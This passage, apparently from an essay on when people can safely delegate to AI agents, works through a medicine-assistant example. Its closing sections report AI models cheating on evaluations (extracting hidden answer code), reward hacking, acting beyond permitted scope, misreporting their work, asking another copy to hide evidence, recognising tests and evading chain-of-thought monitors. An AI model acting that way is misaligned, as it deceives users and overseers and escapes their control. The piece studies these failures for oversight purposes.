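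Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. An agent's consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate on that task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores only 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models. Agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

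The way a test counts repeated attempts can hide this. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five, but it will succeed all five times only 59 per cent of the time. One success may be good enough for a programmer who can discard four bad drafts, but the daughter needs every attempt to succeed because her mother swallows the result each time.

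To test robustness, the researchers made some of the agents' tools fail, changed data formats and reworded the instructions. Most models handled the failed tools and new formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, though how much varied widely between models. This is a problem for a household where an 82-year-old and her daughter will phrase the same request differently.

They also asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was. Calibration measures whether the stated confidence matches the success rate. A perfectly calibrated agent is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. This had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. An assistant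 that is right 70 per cent of the time and reports 70 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the daughter decide which answers to check.

Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. The score rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy improved faster. They kept safety out of the score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The newest models broke the airline's rules less often, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

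Until agents are perfect, two with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how safely someone can delegate to them. The researchers accept that greater capability would solve this problem if it produced an agent that was never wrong, since such an agent would also be perfectly consistent. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

The study covers two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, so another set-up might give different results. It probably overstates the reliability of some models, because the researchers chose settings that reduce random variation where they could. Its scores also don't measure reliability in the engineers' sense. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet specify the range of demands an open-ended agent will meet, and without that there is no single probability of failure to estimate. Their results are good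 evidence that a rising accuracy score does not guarantee dependable behaviour, but the daughter could not use them to estimate how many doses her mother would miss.

### When the system keeps changing

A track record applies to the version of the system that produced it. Suppose the supplier updates the assistant every month. If the assistant handles four releases a day, each version completes about 120 before the next one replaces it. If the daughter restarted her count with each version, she could never put the failure rate below about 2.5 per cent, even after ten years without a mistake.

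An update usually doesn't require gathering all the evidence again. One that changes only the assistant's voice, for example, doesn't affect the evidence about the dispenser. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting the parts it affects. Those parts are hard to identify with a language model, because the same network may read the labels, talk to the mother and decide when to ring the nurse.

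The record can also go out of date even if the software stays the same, because the conditions in the original claim can change. The pharmacy may redesign its website, or the doctor may prescribe a type of medicine the assistant has never handled.

Systems with evolving functionality, whose abilities or behaviour change during use, make this even harder. An assistant that learns from its conversations with the mother may serve her better in June than in January, but its January record is partly about a different system. Records from other households also become less relevant, because each copy has learned from a different person. Pan and colleagues would treat every lasting change a system makes to itself like a repair to a machine, giving the change a version number and testing the system again before anyone relies on the old evidence.

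Updates can make a system more reliable, and records from many versions can show whether they do. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which test cars from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox left autonomous mode on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They took account of miles driven, since a company that drives more will report more of these events. Cruise and Pony AI improved over the period, while Zoox stayed about the same. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2 per cent a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After allowing for this extra variation, they could not distinguish the fall from no change, so a buyer who had assumed independence might have seen progress that the data did not establish.

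### Can a good record justify belief in an opaque system?

Nobody can follow every step by which a large neural network reaches an answer. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) addresses the same problem in computer simulations, which scientists use even though no person could check all the calculations. A process is opaque to someone who cannot access and check every step that would justify its result. If justified belief required such a check, scientists would not be justified in believing most of their simulation results.

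Durán and Formanek propose computational reliabilism instead. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. On this view, a researcher can justifiably believe the result of a reliable simulation without having followed its calculations.

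Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who calls a method reliable must be able to give reasons, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares its results with the world.
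- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers see whether models built in different ways agree.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques bring with them a record of where they have worked.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts judge the assumptions and whether the results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source for most simulations when it stands alone.

These sources give less support to the medicine assistant than to a good simulation. Engineers can verify the dispenser's timer, but nobody has written down a model of good medical advice for the neural network to carry out, so the case for trusting its advice depends mostly on validation. Robustness analysis requires models that really differ. In Durán and Formanek's example, one epidemic simulation represented individual Italians, and another divided the world into regions linked by travel. Because the two were so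 different, their close agreement on when the epidemic would peak was impressive. Two assistants built on the same language model, however, might agree because they share a mistake.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes how Durán later applied the view to deep neural networks. It calls his approach frequentist, meaning that justification depends on how often the algorithm is right. His approach therefore has the same limits as track records. The daughter also has to decide which record counts, because the same assistant might be right about 99.9 per cent of all drug questions and much less often about blood thinners in women over eighty. Durán and Formanek themselves warn that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in another.

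They also leave open where the chain of reliable processes ends. If a supplier uses a language model to grade the assistant's answers, someone needs a reason to trust the grader. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge safety violations in their own study, and they list this as a limitation.

Computational reliabilism holds that a belief based on a computer's output is justified if the process that produced the output is right most of the time. This answers the objection that nobody should rely on a machine they cannot see into, since a patient cannot inspect her pharmacist's reasoning either, and she has good grounds for taking the pharmacist's advice. But being right most of the time may be far too little to justify an action. If an assistant is right about 99 drug combinations in 100, the patient is justified in believing it when it says tonight's painkiller is safe, but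 she should still ring the pharmacist if a mistake could kill her.

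## Competence: does it have the skill, and know its limits?

Suppose the mother's kidneys have weakened with age, so she needs lower doses of some drugs than most adults do. One assistant knows the standard adult doses but ignores kidney function, so whenever she asks how much of a painkiller she can take, it gives her the dose for a healthy forty-year-old. A second assistant accounts for her kidneys and works out the right dose, but in one conversation out of ten, at random, it misstates it.

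The first assistant lacks a skill that this household needs. Its supplier could still honestly report a success rate of 99 per cent, because most customers have healthy kidneys. The second assistant has the skill but sometimes makes mistakes. If the daughter asks it three times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong dose falls from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent, provided the mistakes are independent. Repeating the question doesn't help with the first assistant, which gives the same wrong dose each time. To discover that it lacks the skill, she has to ask about a patient like her mother and compare the answer with a pharmacist's.

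### Knowing when to hand the task back

No assistant will have every skill, so a competent one also has to know its limits. It should stop if it can't read a label, ask which drug the mother means by "my little white one", and refer a question about her kidneys to the pharmacist if it has no data on them. In software, knowing its limits takes the place of the self-confidence that Castelfranchi and Falcone look for in a trustee.

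An assistant that knows less can be the better choice if it is good at recognizing which questions to leave to a person. Under the earlier values, a right answer is worth 10, a wrong one −40, and a question left to a person 5. Over 100 questions, an assistant that answers everything and gets 95 right is worth 950 − 200 = 750. One that gets 85 right and 1 wrong, and passes the other 14 to the pharmacist, is worth 850 − 40 + 70 = 880. An assistant can also be too cautious. If it passed all 100 questions to the pharmacist, it would make no mistakes but would be worth only 500.

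The earlier threshold of 0.9 now applies to each question separately, so the assistant has to estimate its chance of being right every time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. An assistant with this bias might ring the pharmacist about a vitamin pill but answer the question about the blood thinner itself. If it reports 95 per cent confidence on a set of hard questions and gets only 70 per cent right, each answer is worth −5 on average, when passing the question on would have been worth 5.

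The same study found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, give more nuanced estimates. That is encouraging, but an assistant can return the right questions to the user only if its designers make it act on those estimates.

### What success at a hard task proves

If a new pharmacist explains a rare drug interaction well, the daughter will assume that he can also count out 28 tablets. This is usually a safe inference with people, but AI systems often succeed at things most people find hard and fail at things almost anyone can do.

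Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that problems hard for humans are also hard for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent of the problems, against 67 per cent for the average person, and its failures were unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Other participants then predicted whether ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would solve particular problems. They expected less success on harder problems in both cases. Their predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply with difficulty as their predictions for a person, but should not have fallen at all.

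In a further experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. Yet 34 per cent of participants ended up choosing the AI for both kinds when it had a name and a chatty manner, compared with 15 per cent when it appeared as an anonymous black box. Dreyfuss and Raux explain this by supposing that people credit an agent with a single general ability, and so infer from the AI's advantage on hard problems that it is also better at easy ones.

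The mistake made little difference in this experiment. With ten problems of each kind, giving everything to the AI yields about 13 successes, and the best policy yields about 14. The mistake would do more harm in a household where the easy part of the job is also the dangerous part, such as counting out tablets.

The same habit can make people trust a system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some mistakes made by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All these answers were equally useless, but some were sensible misunderstandings and others were bizarre. For example, if someone asked which car seat to buy, the chatbot might explain where in the car to fit one, or it might talk about baby food. After seeing the sensible mistakes, 49 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles. After seeing the bizarre ones, only 39 per cent did, although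 most of the chatbot's answers were very useful. A bizarre answer from a person would be a good reason to doubt everything else he said, but it was a much weaker reason to doubt this chatbot's other answers.

People seem to make the same kind of projection about an AI's choices as about its skills. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people project their own choices onto an AI about as strongly as onto other people, but their average predictions were much more accurate for other people.

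A more capable system can do worse in practice if it misleads users about what it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan illustrate this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) with two models. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. If there are 100 questions of each type, a user who sees that the first model is limited gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. A user impressed by the second model gives it all 300 questions, and it gets a third of them wrong.

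Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The researchers used these data to score eight models on how well their performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest when mistakes mattered little and lowest when they mattered a great deal.

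That result is weaker than the calculus example. In the highest-stakes case, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so GPT-4 only narrowly came last. The test also used a small language model, trained on the survey answers, to predict people's expectations, and the models tested are now several generations old. The example with the two calculators needs no data because it shows only that such a reversal can happen.

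A later study, however, found no clear evidence that errors on easy tasks put people off an AI tool more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The researchers expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more. The average bid was 23 cents after those errors and 25 cents after errors on complex diagrams, a difference that chance could easily explain.

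Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can tolerate an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. People rely on a calculator without hesitation because they know it is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Participants in the study saw a clear pattern in ten attempts at one kind of task, whereas the daughter sees a few answers from an assistant that does many kinds.

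People may also learn less from errors than they should. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. If people bid what they thought the chance was worth, their estimate of success fell from 54 to 42 per cent, while the success rate they had observed fell from 90 to 50 per cent. But they had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some of their doubt may have been about their own skill.

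### Confident explanations and confident users

The daughter could avoid some of this guesswork if the assistant's answers showed how likely they were to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with users' confidence in those answers. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, which users don't normally see. The researchers recorded these probabilities for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and used a similar method for short trivia answers from GPT-4o. They then showed people the models' answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

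People overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the model's internal probability is higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Users who had read the explanations rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. The models therefore contained useful information about their own errors that their explanations did not convey.

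In one set of answers, people trusted those with long explanations most, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while others consisted of little more than "I am sure" or "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible, because developers tune models on people's preferences and people tend to prefer longer explanations.

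The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. On easier questions, people would have less room to overestimate the models.

When Steyvers and colleagues selected cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted. An assistant that says "I'm not sure" is therefore much more useful to the mother if she can ring a pharmacist.

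Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Of the eleven tasks they asked about, supplying sources was the one where trust in ChatGPT's ability correlated most strongly with a student's overall trust in it, even though ChatGPT was known for inventing references. Bouyzourn and Birch take this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

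The survey's figures support a milder conclusion. Students trusted ChatGPT least for sources, averaging 2.19 out of 5, so most of them seem to have known about the problem. Trust in its sources had a correlation of only 0.31 with overall trust, and the next two tasks were close behind at 0.24 and 0.23. Perhaps the few who trusted its references trusted it in general. Belief in ChatGPT's expertise correlated much more strongly with overall trust, at 0.55. This supports the idea that users' trust depends heavily on how competent a system seems, which is a problem if long, fluent explanations can make it seem more competent than it is.

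### Delegating what one cannot check

People have the most to gain from delegating jobs they cannot do themselves. The daughter can't work out whether two drugs interact, so she has a strong reason to ask the assistant, but the same ignorance prevents her from checking its answers or tracking how often it is right. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, when people overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right 39 per cent of the time.

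People also delegate many tasks they could easily do themselves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how often people said they would use AI for simple tasks with how often they did. Almost nobody expected to use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54 per cent did. More than 21 per cent used it to work out what day it would be two days after a Monday. In both cases, users could have spotted a wrong answer immediately. A user whose experience comes mostly from such tasks learns little about how well AI answers questions she can't check.

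Checking a machine's work is sometimes much easier than doing it. A computer science student told Bouyzourn and Birch that he trusted ChatGPT to debug his code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Anyone can look up whether a reference exists, and another student in the study stopped trusting ChatGPT with complex work after doing so. Medical advice is rarely so easy to check. A patient may feel fine for a week after taking two drugs that should not be combined.

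The daughter lacks the knowledge to check the assistant's answers, but she could ask a pharmacist to mark 20 of its answers to questions like her mother's. If all 20 were right, she could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate on such questions was below about 14 per cent. That assurance would be too weak for questions about the blood thinner, but if a few answers were wrong, they could show her which questions not to ask the assistant. She should test the questions that matter most, including simple ones, because the assistant may answer others correctly and still get these wrong.

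### Competence in care and advice

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors assessed four chatbots' answers to 222 medical questions of the kind patients ask. They found problems in 21.6 to 43.2 per cent of the answers, depending on the chatbot, and judged 5 to 13 per cent unsafe. Newer models may well do better. But a test like this starts with a written question, whereas part of the skill in care and advice is finding out what the person needs.

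*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Britain in which 1,298 people were given written medical scenarios and asked to imagine being the patient. They had to name possible causes and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some worked with one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

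When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People working with the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, which was worse than the control group. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

The transcripts show that knowledge was lost at two points. In conversation with real users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66 to 73 per cent of cases. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were not good at picking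 the right ones. Perfect medical knowledge could have added only about 5 points to the 94.9 per cent, so most of the possible improvement was in the conversation.

Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and argue that AI systems for patients will need similar skills. Small differences in wording also had serious effects. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

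Ordinary tests did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on examination questions about the same conditions while the people using it scored below 20 per cent. When language models played the patients in place of human participants, they did better than the real participants, and their success in naming conditions was unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult.

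The trial is limited evidence about current assistants because it ran in 2024 with that year's models, and the participants were imagining symptoms rather than suffering from them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to know more medicine, but say it is unclear whether users will do any better. The trial also does not rule out that a model could learn to interview. It does show that a supplier who wants to claim that an assistant gives advice competently has to test it with the kind of people who will use it.

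The daughter can do a little of this herself. One participant in the trial seems to have held back some information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. The daughter could similarly ask her mother to tell the assistant, in her own words, that she feels dizzy, but not to mention the new tablet she started on Monday. A competent assistant would ask whether her medicines had changed.

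## Priorities: what will it put first when aims conflict?

Suppose the daughter has to choose between two medicine assistants that have each worked for a year in a household like her mother's. Both released every tablet on time, ordered every refill and sent the right questions to the pharmacist. They differ only in how they rank two aims. The dose-first assistant puts getting the tablets taken above everything else, while the choice-first assistant puts the patient's informed choice first and lets her decline a tablet once she understands what that could do to her.

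Neither patient refused a dose all year, so the two aims never conflicted and the machines' records are identical. The daughter picks a machine without knowing which aim it would put first.

One day her mother says she won't take her water tablet, because she is going to a funeral and doesn't want to spend it looking for a toilet. The choice-first assistant would tell her what skipping it might do, offer to ask the pharmacist whether she could take it later, and note that she had declined. The dose-first assistant would remind her every five minutes and tell her that her daughter will worry. It wouldn't mention taking the tablet later, because she might forget.

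### Defining priorities by behaviour

A system's priorities are what it puts first in its behaviour when instructions, interests or values conflict. The daughter can ask about them without deciding whether the assistant cares about anything. They include what the system would put first in conflicts that haven't happened yet, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The dose-first assistant had the same priorities all year, although nobody had seen it act on them.

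Few rankings are absolute. An assistant might accept a refused vitamin pill but ring the nurse about a refused blood thinner, so the daughter needs to know which refusals it will accept. She also needs to know what it does when a refusal isn't informed, for instance because an infection has left her mother confused. A family could reasonably want the assistant to give the dose somewhat more priority in that case.

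An assistant's behaviour in familiar conflicts may not reveal its reasons, but those reasons can change what it does in conflicts the daughter hasn't considered. One assistant may respect refusals because its designers ranked the patient's wishes first, and another because complaints lower its score. They will act alike as long as every ignored refusal leads to a complaint. When the patient is too forgetful to complain, only the first will still respect her refusals. If the two would act alike in every possible conflict, the difference in their reasons couldn't affect her mother's care.

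Priorities also differ from competence. An assistant that keeps nagging because it misheard "no" lacks a skill, and a better microphone might fix the problem. If it records the refusal correctly and keeps nagging anyway, the problem is its priorities, which a better microphone won't change.

The daughter can't learn which assistant she has from a year without conflicts. Both were equally likely to produce those 1,460 releases, so if she thought the odds were even at the start, she should still think so after one year or ten. The only evidence is how the assistant responds when her mother refuses a dose. If her mother refuses three doses in a year and the assistant respects all three, the daughter can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it overrides fewer than 63 per cent of refusals. Lowering that figure below 5 per cent would require 59 respected refusals in a row, which would take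 about 20 years at that rate.

### How priorities go wrong

The fault may lie in the instruction, as when the daughter says "make sure she never misses a dose" but means "unless she has a good reason". Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that the more autonomous an assistant is, the more room there is for accidents caused by badly specified or misread instructions. A timer with the wrong setting repeats the same mistake every morning until someone corrects it, while an agent can make a week of different phone calls and orders based on a misreading before anyone notices. The daughter can rewrite the instruction afterwards, but to prevent the harm she would have had to think of the funeral in advance.

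Rewriting the instruction does little if training rewarded something else. Developers train a model partly by scoring its outputs and strengthening whatever scores well, which may not be what they wanted. If a supplier scores its assistant on how many doses patients confirm taking, training may favour an assistant that badgers people until they press the "taken" button. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model can also learn bad behaviour from its training examples. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) imagine a medical assistant trained on an internet forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses. It would probably give convincing but unsafe advice, although nobody asked it to.

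In both of those cases the system departs from what its makers intended, but a system can also do exactly what they intended and fail the user because it serves someone else. Manzini and colleagues describe a person who thinks of a booking assistant as a trusted friend who arranges holidays to suit her. The assistant is designed to be more likely to book flights and hotels from companies that have paid for access to her. She may never find out, because an honest assistant would also book a paying hotel if it were the best one, and if it is slightly worse, she still gets a decent room and never sees the one she would have preferred.

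At least four parties can have a stake in what an assistant does:

- **The user.** In the medicine case there are two, and they may disagree. The daughter wants to hear about every skipped tablet, and her mother would rather she didn't.
- **The deployer**, meaning the company that turns a model into a product. Here it might be a pharmacy chain, which earns more when the assistant orders branded drugs.
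- **The developer**, which built the underlying model. It may want to keep the mother's conversations to train the next one.
- **Third parties.** A nurse on a busy phone line doesn't want a call about every dizzy spell, and other patients lose out if the assistant stockpiles a scarce medicine.

Manzini and colleagues point out that developers usually have a commercial reason to look after users, since people stick with products that serve them well. But profit and other aims can also conflict with users' interests, and users can rarely see what a system optimises for. If the pharmacy chain designed its assistant to favour expensive brands, more testing by the chain won't fix the problem, because the assistant would pass. The daughter needs a law or contract that forbids the practice.

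Companies that deploy a model can also shift its priorities without retraining it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's guide to the model suggests standing instructions that a company can put in its product. These instructions tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check before any irreversible or destructive action. A pharmacy chain could leave out the instruction to check. The developer's tests may therefore not show how the model will behave in the chain's product.

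### Why obedience is not enough

Obedience alone doesn't give an assistant the right priorities. The mother and daughter have given it opposite instructions about skipped tablets, and it can't obey both. Obedience can also harm people outside the household. If the daughter tells the assistant to get extra sleeping tablets by claiming the last box was lost, an obedient assistant will lie to the pharmacist.

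Manzini and colleagues hold that justified trust requires alignment as well as competence, and they define alignment to include both benevolence and integrity. The lie to the pharmacist is a failure of integrity, even if it helps the daughter. Gabriel and colleagues argue that assistants should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, and follow principles suited to the field they work in. They think society should settle these principles, which include laws, norms and ethical standards, through fair deliberation. This explains why the assistant should refuse to lie, but it doesn't settle whether the daughter should hear about the water tablet. General principles of privacy and safety lead to different answers, and someone still has to decide which comes first in this house.

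Suppose an assistant helps a daughter care for her mother. If it overrode its instructions whenever it judged that it knew better, it would be worse than an obedient one, because it might be wrong about the facts and the family couldn't plan around it. A sensible compromise is to let it decline or ask questions fairly freely, but to be much stricter about actions that nobody authorised. A question only delays a task until the daughter answers, whereas she can't take back medical records that the assistant has sent to a stranger. The rule needs exceptions for emergencies such as her mother collapsing, when waiting for permission would be dangerous, so the daughter should authorise the assistant in advance to call an ambulance.

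### What developers and evaluators found in 2026

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but could not get a robust figure because the model cheated so often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up.

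| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR's estimate of the model's ability varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored cheating attempts. The lowest estimate makes most sense for a delegator, who wants the job done by permitted means. Even that estimate is a little generous, since it treats cheating like an honest failure, and cheating can do more harm because it looks like success. METR adds that the wording of the task and the surrounding instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might behave better or worse in another product.

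In September, OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reports that the model continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. The article also reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, at times failing to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done.

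The same model had become better at finishing difficult jobs. In an interview quoted in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and having it avoid "laziness" and keep going when it meets an obstacle. Delegators also want persistence, which Castelfranchi and Falcone list among the beliefs behind trust. One possible explanation is that training a model to get past obstacles also teaches it to treat a missing permission as an obstacle. OpenAI had not established the cause, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the company planned to investigate.

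Tests of an earlier model in the series make incompetence a less likely explanation. Britain's AI Security Institute ran simulated cybersecurity exercises with GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes acted outside the permitted scope even when the instructions explicitly ruled that out. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning, then took it anyway because it reasoned that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran the exercises without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

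OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The medicine assistant would do something similar if it wrote "refill ordered" and left out that the pharmacy had only half the tablets.

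GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of any model in a test of reward hacking by Gray Swan, an AI security startup. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives its rate as 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios and the highest rate as 62.8 per cent, for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The size of that gap suggests that reward hacking depends heavily on how developers build and train their models. The result doesn't make GPT-6.2 Astra the best choice for every job, since a model that rarely cheats on a test can still give an incomplete account of its work. A delegator should look for results on the kind of conflict her own task is likely to produce.

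### What evidence a delegator could have

The easiest evidence to get is a statement of principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether its models fail to follow those principles, so the company doesn't treat the statement as proof of conduct. A statement is still useful if it is specific enough to breach. "We put patients first" commits a supplier to very little. The daughter could test a statement like "Nobody pays us to favour a brand, and the assistant accepts a refusal after one explanation", and she would have grounds for complaint if it turned out to be false.

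Tests that create conflicts between aims provide better evidence than an ordinary record, which lacks such situations. OpenAI tests whether its agents get round explicit refusals, conceal obstacles from users, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and, under deception of users, a test with a broken search tool.

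The daughter can stage conflicts at home. If she put vitamins in the dispenser, she could run through 59 refusals in a few days instead of 20 years. She would learn more, though, from a dozen different refusals, in which her mother is tired, or cross, or has misunderstood what the tablet is for. She could also ask for a drug that has a cheap and an expensive version, and see which the assistant orders.

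Such tests cover only the conflicts that someone thought of, and the system may recognise them as tests. OpenAI warns that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In one study, OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly meaning reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the reverse of the obvious worry that a model will behave well in the test and badly afterwards. OpenAI thinks that what a model takes the test to be about may help explain the gap.

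A test score can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is in real use. Scores are still somewhat useful for comparing models, because those that did better in OpenAI's tests also tended to do better in real use. But a developer that reports violations in 2 per cent of test runs has not shown that users will see them in 2 per cent of real tasks. In the household, spreading the staged refusals over several weeks of normal use would make them harder to recognise as staged.

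The daughter would most like to know how the assistant behaves when nobody is watching. She can't observe that directly, but she can check evidence the assistant doesn't control, such as the number of tablets left in the box or the pharmacy's list of orders. The assistant's log is weaker evidence, because a system that misreports its work will produce a log that looks in order. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra included inaccurate accounts of its own actions.

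Developers can monitor their systems on a much larger scale. OpenAI says it monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools. Monitoring covers real tasks, including conflicts that no tester imagined, but it protects people only from the behaviour it detects. Developers also look for departures from what they themselves want, so their monitoring would not flag a booking assistant they had designed to favour paying hotels.

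The remaining possibility is to look inside the system. Much of this work relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It can be revealing, as the British tests showed, but a model can act on considerations it never writes down. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope, but that its chain of thought was harder to monitor. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, that model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. So when a model's behaviour improves, outsiders may be less able to check why. Some researchers study the network's internal activity directly. Manzini and colleagues want developers to invest in that work, but no household could do it.

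METR took some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct. The cheating was fairly open, and OpenAI had caught and shared other incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models show far fewer faults, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Telling whether they had really improved would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation doesn't provide. METR did its own evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

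## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

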